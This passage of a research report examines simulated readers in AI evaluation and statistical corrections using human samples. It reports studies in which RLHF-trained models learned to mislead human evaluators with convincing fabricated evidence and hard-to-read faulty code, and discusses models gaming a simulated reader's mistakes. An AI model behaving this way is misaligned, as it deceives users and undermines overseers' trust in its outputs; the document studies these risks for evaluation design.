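Even without clever exploitation, training against a simulated reader can teach a model wording that has the desired effect on that reader but not on people. In Petridis and colleagues' tests, models assigned "possible" an average probability of about 51%, while people assigned it about 37%. If Band and colleagues' reward came from a reader like those models, a model that was right 51% of the time would learn to say "possible". Its answers would seem perfectly calibrated in the simulation but too doubtful to people.

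A model can also learn to exploit a simulated reader's stranger mistakes during training. The correlation of 0.788 for belief misalignment comes from dialogues by models that had not trained on the score. Training on the score makes high-scoring replies more common, whether they score well because they are honest or because the reader made an error. If the reader sometimes concludes that a charity has dropped its plans after hearing about them at length, training could teach a model playing a charity worker to stop mentioning them. Band and colleagues considered the general risk serious enough to add a penalty, but none of these studies has shown a model learning to satisfy a simulated reader while failing with people.

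LACIE's results include one disagreement between the simulated listener and people after training. The simulated listener accepted 55% of the trained Mistral model's right answers, down from 76% for the original model, while people accepted 81%, down from 84%. The two tests used different samples of questions, but these results suggest that the simulation exaggerated how much hedging leads people to reject right answers.

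### Hedges that people ignore

A simulated reader that responds too strongly to hedges may reward hedges that are too weak to protect people. Suppose a developer used Mistral Small as the reader and counted an answer as rejected whenever Mistral would rely on it less than half the time. In Wang and Hu's experiment, Mistral relied on 33% of answers with moderate markers such as "I think it's", so a wrong answer that opened this way would earn the full reward. The model being trained would have no reason to hedge more strongly. But people in the original game relied on 54% of such answers, so they would still use the model's mistakes more than half the time.

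This calculation combines results from separate studies, and nobody has trained a model this way and tested it. The risk is probably greatest in languages such as Japanese, where people often hedge simply to be polite.

### What the tests on people answer

The tests with human readers in LACIE and in Band and colleagues' study are the best evidence against these worries. In both, a model trained only on simulated reactions helped real readers tell right answers from wrong ones, or judge how likely an answer was to be right. If the models had learned wording that worked only on the simulated reader, people would have gained little.

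The two tests differed in how much the speaker could adapt its wording to the simulated reader. LACIE's listener scored a fixed set of answers before training started, so the speaker could not try new wording on it and keep what worked. Band and colleagues' model did this throughout its reinforcement learning, so their human result is stronger evidence, though the penalty for drifting limited how far the model could search. Neither result guarantees that a longer or less restricted training run would turn out as well. Developers should therefore test the finished model's text on people, because any earlier measure of agreement between simulated and human readers covers only the wording the model used then.

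These tests provide much less evidence about readers who know too much or share the system's mistakes. LACIE hid the answers from its listener and left out questions that its judges could answer. Band and colleagues told everyone to ignore what they knew. Outside such experiments, people use what they know to decide whether to believe an AI, and some know more than others. Both studies also trained models that are now old, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Current models may learn a reader's weaknesses faster.

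### When people are the target

Even a simulated reader that matched people perfectly could be a bad target, because people can be wrong about which answers are right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a model for human approval in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually means training one model to predict people's judgements, then training another to get high scores from the first.

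One of their rewards was a very simple simulated reader. Human checkers tended to judge a program by trying it on two or three easy cases, so the reward counted a program as correct if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule simulated the checkers well by the usual standards, since its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one checker and another. The correlation between their verdicts and whether the program was really correct was only 0.49.

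The researchers also trained models to answer questions about long passages. One reward came from people's judgements of arguments for an answer, and another from general preferences between chatbots' replies. Evaluators then had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they approved these shares of the wrong outputs:

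| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. On the passages, the trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the tests the checkers wrote.

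Other researchers dispute how much of this came from ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but when they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The increases in the table are therefore poor evidence of what a properly built training run would do.

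People approved 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs even before the disputed training began. A simulated reader that copied them accurately would approve about as many, and a model trained to win its approval would get the same reward for a convincing wrong answer as for a right one.

Both LACIE and Band and colleagues avoided this problem by combining the reader's reaction with an answer key. A wrong answer that convinced the reader lowered the reward, so training with a gullible reader encouraged the model to hedge. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. For questions with no answer key, such as whether a business plan is sound, a developer can train only on the reader's approval, and a reader that is as easily persuaded as people will reward persuasion.

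## Correcting simulated results with human data

An evaluator can use a small human sample to estimate a simulated reader's error, then remove that error from the results of a much larger simulated sample. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration, which is unrelated to whether an AI's confidence matches its accuracy. Unlike "validate-then-simulate", this method doesn't require the model to resemble people. A poor resemblance makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

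### The estimator

In an invented example, an evaluator wants to know what share of an AI system's confidently worded answers people would use. A simulated reader judges 10,000 of the answers and uses 43% of them. The evaluator then shows another 200 answers to 200 people, one each, and gives the same 200 to the simulated reader. The people use 87% and the simulated reader uses 45%, so the simulation is 42 points too low on the shared answers. Adding 42 points to the large simulated sample gives 85%. In general,

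corrected mean = mean of the *N* simulated responses + average of (human − simulated) over the *n* shared items

The corrected figure is 2 points below the people's 87% because the simulated reader used the 200 shared answers slightly more often than the other 10,000. This suggests the shared answers happened to be a little easier to accept than usual.

Survey statisticians have long used this formula under the name "difference estimator", as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch*. When the predictions come from a machine learning model, researchers call the method prediction-powered inference, or PPI. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give its variance as

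Var(simulated) / *N* + Var(human − simulated) / *n*

Simulated responses are easy to generate, so *N* can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The second term shrinks only with more people or a better simulation.

Without a correction, adding simulated responses narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) uses this to measure a simulation's quality. It finds how many simulated responses an evaluator can use before the confidence intervals become too narrow to be valid, and treats that number as the size of the human sample the model is equivalent to.

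### How much precision the simulation adds

The correction can also make an estimate worse than the human data alone. If the simulated reader's choices have little to do with people's, the 2-point adjustment in the example is only noise. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ:

estimate = human mean + λ × (simulated mean over the *N* responses − simulated mean over the *n* shared items)

A weight of 0 leaves out the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. In the example, a weight of 0.5 would give 86%.

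The best weight depends on ρ, the correlation between human and simulated responses to the same items. With that weight and a very large simulated sample, the variance is (1 − ρ²) times what the human data alone would give, so *n* people provide the precision of

*n* / (1 − ρ²)

people. For 200 people, assuming that human and simulated responses vary equally, the equivalent sample sizes are:

| Correlation | Weight of 1 | Best weight |
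|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 125 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 556 |

If about half of the people use the answers, a sample of 200 has a 95% margin of error of 6.9 percentage points. Adding simulated responses reduces that to 6.0 points if their correlation with the human responses is 0.5, but only to 6.8 if it is 0.2. The simulated sample doesn't have to be enormous, since adding 2,000 simulated responses to the 200 human ones gives the precision of 259 people at a correlation of 0.5.

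The formula uses the correlation between individual responses, so Mistral Small's rank correlation of 0.84 with people, which compares 15 average rates, can't go into it. If an evaluator wanted the overall reliance rate for equal numbers of strongly, moderately and weakly worded answers, Mistral Small's average rates for the three markers would have a correlation of about 0.63 with individual human choices, giving 200 human decisions the precision of about 330. But the evaluator could get the same gain without a model by fixing how many answers of each type people see. For strongly worded answers alone, the simulation helps only if it predicts which of those answers people will use, or which people will use them.

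### Mixed-subjects designs

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies PPI to experiments. It treats people's responses as the gold standard and a model's predictions as "potentially informative observations". It also includes a way to choose how many people and how many predictions to pay for, given how well the predictions match people's responses.

The gains so far are small. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas and got the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. This implies a correlation of about 0.35 between the predictions and the human decisions. In another test on two large social surveys, with 100 human responses, the gain reached 14%. Better models may raise these figures, but people often answer the same question differently on different days, and no model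 can predict that variation.

*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using predictions. It used two experiments, each with 600 people, that tested whether making organ donation or green energy the default changes people's choices. GPT-5.4 predicted each person's choice from a long profile based on 500 earlier survey answers.

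| | Organ donation | Green energy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predictions and choices | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Effect measured in people (points) | 4 | 25 |
| Effect when predictions fill in each person's missing choice (points) | −28 | −20 |
| Change in variance with a weight of 1 | +36% | +8% |
| Change in variance with a fitted weight | −2% | −14% |

Using predictions to fill in the choice each person would have made in the other group reversed the direction of both effects. Using the fitted weight left the estimates unchanged and made them slightly more precise. A simple regression on ten scores from the same survey answers did as well or better, cutting variance by 4% and 14%. An evaluator who already has relevant information about participants, such as how often they check answers, should therefore try using it before paying for simulated responses.

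### What the correction assumes

The people and items in the human sample must represent those in the simulated sample. The easiest way to ensure this is to choose both samples at random from the same list. If the 200 people all come from an online panel, the corrected result describes people on that panel.

The simulated responses must also come from the same model and prompt in both samples, and the evaluator can't use the shared human data to train the model or improve the prompt. Otherwise the simulation will look more accurate on the shared items than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

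The weight must also be estimated from data, and small samples give poor estimates. Mani and colleagues show that, for normally distributed data, the weighted method improves on human data alone only when the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 people. Using the same people to choose the weight and calculate the result also tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. Splitting the sample in half avoids this but raises the threshold to 1/√(*n*/2 − 2), so with a correlation of 0.2 an evaluator would need more than 54 people before the simulation helped. These thresholds are only a rough guide for reliance, which is a yes-or-no outcome and so not normally distributed.

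Decisions by the same person aren't independent either, so a study like *REL-A.I.* should calculate its uncertainty by player.

### A correction can fail on the next system

A correction is an average over a particular mix of answers. Take two invented systems that use only strong and weak markers, and assume that people and Mistral Small rely on each type at the average rates from the *REL-A.I.* comparison. An evaluator collects human data on system A, finds that the simulation is 34.7 points too low, and applies the same correction to system B:

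| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with strong markers | 80% | 20% |
| Answers with weak markers | 20% | 80% |
| Reliance, people | 71.2% | 24.9% |
| Reliance, simulation | 36.5% | 17.5% |
| Reliance, simulation with A's correction | 71.2% | 52.2% |

The correction is exact for A but raises the error for B from 7 points to 27, because nearly all of Mistral Small's error is on strong markers. Separate corrections for the two markers would fix this example. But a real new system may also write longer explanations, cite sources or state its confidence as a number, and the old human data may contain nothing similar. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) states the general condition that the difference between human and simulated responses must have the same distribution in the old data and the new.

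*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tests this condition for each new system with a small sample of trusted ratings. Landesberg and Narayan fitted a correction to a cheap model's scores for one AI system's answers, then applied it to four other systems that answered the same 4,961 questions. The correction worked for three. For the fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful, the corrected scores were 0.31 too high on average, a large error compared with the paper's example score of 0.72. The trusted ratings came from GPT-5, not people, so the study supports the procedure but gives no evidence about human trust.

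An evaluator could run the same check on the new system by showing people 50 of its answers. The estimate of the remaining error would have a standard error of around 7 points, so the check could detect system B's 27-point error but could not rule out an error of 5 points.

A related problem appears in predictions of whether AI agents will complete a task. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) adjusted its predictions to account for each new model's overall success rate, but the predicted chance of success for GPT-5 mini was still off by 14 percentage points.

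The direction of the error can differ between settings. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* reports that simulated outcomes shrink the effects of product changes towards zero, whereas simulations of social science experiments usually exaggerate effects. A correction from one setting could therefore increase the error in the other.

### Overreliance needs wrong answers

Right and wrong answers need separate corrections too. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time, and people use 85% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A simulated reader with competence leakage uses 80% and 20%, respectively. Overall use is then 82.5% for people and 74% for the simulation. Adding 8.5 points corrects the simulation's overall rate, but adding the same 8.5 points to its rate for wrong answers gives an overreliance rate of 28.5%, less than half the true 60%.

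A random sample of answers doesn't solve this, because few of them will be wrong. About 20 of 200 answers from this system would be wrong, and an overreliance rate based on 20 responses has a margin of error of more than 20 points. Showing people 100 right and 100 wrong answers reduces the margin to about 10 points. The evaluator can then combine the rates for right and wrong answers, weighting each by how often the system actually gives that kind of answer.

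Hullman and colleagues describe design-based supervised learning, a version of the correction for samples in which some answers are more likely to be selected than others. The evaluator must know each answer's chance of selection, and so must have an answer key before the study starts. The wrong answers should be mistakes the system actually made, because people may find invented mistakes easier to spot, and a simulated reader's error on invented mistakes may differ from its error on real ones.

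### A study design

Suppose a developer wants to choose how a medical assistant should hedge. Testing 20 candidate wordings in five subjects, with both right and wrong answers for each combination, requires 200 conditions.

1. **Set the decision rule.** The developer might adopt a new wording if it lowers overreliance by at least 10 points and lowers the use of right answers by no more than 5. The rule determines which errors in the simulation matter.

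2. **Simulate all 200 conditions and choose the decisive ones.** These include the current wording, the most promising alternatives and any conditions that could reverse the choice between them. The developer should also test a few randomly chosen rejects.

3. **Run a pilot.** van Loon and Kanopka (2026) suggest this in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, a guide to free software for such studies, with 100 people as an example. The pilot estimates how well simulated and human responses correlate in each condition. With 100 people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so the pilot can distinguish a useless simulation from a good one but not 0.2 from 0.3.

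4. **Test people on the decisive conditions.** The sample should include plenty of wrong answers, and each wording should get its own correction. Extra people should go where the simulation is least reliable. On two surveys, *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) matched the precision of an ordinary human survey with 10% to 11% fewer human responses by allocating them this way. Its forecasts of which questions would be difficult had rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.48 with the actual difficulty.

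5. **Repeat part of the human study with new people.** The repeat shows how much two human samples differ by chance, which is the best a simulation could be expected to do. Wang and Hu could only estimate this from averages, so researchers should publish the individual choices.

6. **Compare the simulation with simple baselines.** At a minimum, it should beat a prediction of no effect and a single rate for each type of marker.

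7. **Hold out whole wording styles.** The evaluator could fit the correction without any first-person hedges, for example, and then test it on those. Holding out random answers is a much easier test, because similar wordings remain in the data used for the correction. If the correction is meant for future AI systems, the evaluator should hold out a whole system as well.

8. **Report levels as well as correlations.** Readers need the human, simulated and corrected rates, separately for right and wrong answers, with the effect of each wording.

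Confidence intervals should include the uncertainty in the correction. When Landesberg and Narayan calculated 95% intervals from uncorrected scores, none contained the true value in 50 runs. When only 5% of the answers had trusted ratings, uncertainty about the correction made up about 90% of the total variance, so an interval that reflects only the size of the simulated sample would be far too narrow.

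### Whether it saves anything

A developer who collects human data to correct a simulation may end up with enough to answer the question without it. Hullman and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and it is hard to rebut for small studies. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two wordings, a study needs about 390 people per wording. A simulation with a correlation of 0.35 would reduce that to about 345. At $5 per person, the developer would save about $450 in total, less than the likely cost of building and checking the simulation.

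Even under optimistic assumptions, most of the budget should go to human responses. In an example from van Loon and Kanopka, the budget is $5,000, each human response costs $5, and each prediction costs one cent. The best design spends 97% of the budget on 970 people and the rest on predictions for 7,500 simulated participants. It is as precise as a study of about 1,900 people, but the example uses artificial data in which predictions correlate with outcomes at roughly 0.64 in one group and 0.77 in the other. With a correlation near 0.35, the gain would probably be closer to 10%.

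Correction is more worthwhile in large studies, because the same percentage reduction saves more participants. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9,800 people per wording, so a correlation of 0.35 would save about 1,200 of them, or $6,000 per wording. Testing whether hedges work differently in different subjects also takes many people. Hullman and colleagues cite the statistician Andrew Gelman's estimate that such interactions can need 16 times as many people as a main effect. If suitable predictions already exist, using them costs almost nothing, and Arbour and colleagues recommend doing so routinely because, with a fitted weight, poor predictions do little harm.

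*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes that once a corrected simulation passes a test of equivalence with people, researchers use it alone for large volumes of estimates. But such tests are easy to pass when the human effect is small, and a pass is weak evidence that the simulation will still match people when the system's wording changes. The paper excludes safety-critical claims that lack independent human validation, which would rule out most claims about overreliance on medical answers.

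For the medical assistant, most of the saving would come from choosing which conditions to test with people. Testing all 200 with 390 people each would take 78,000 responses and cost $390,000, while testing six would cost $11,700. No statistical correction would cover the other 194, because they would have only simulated responses.
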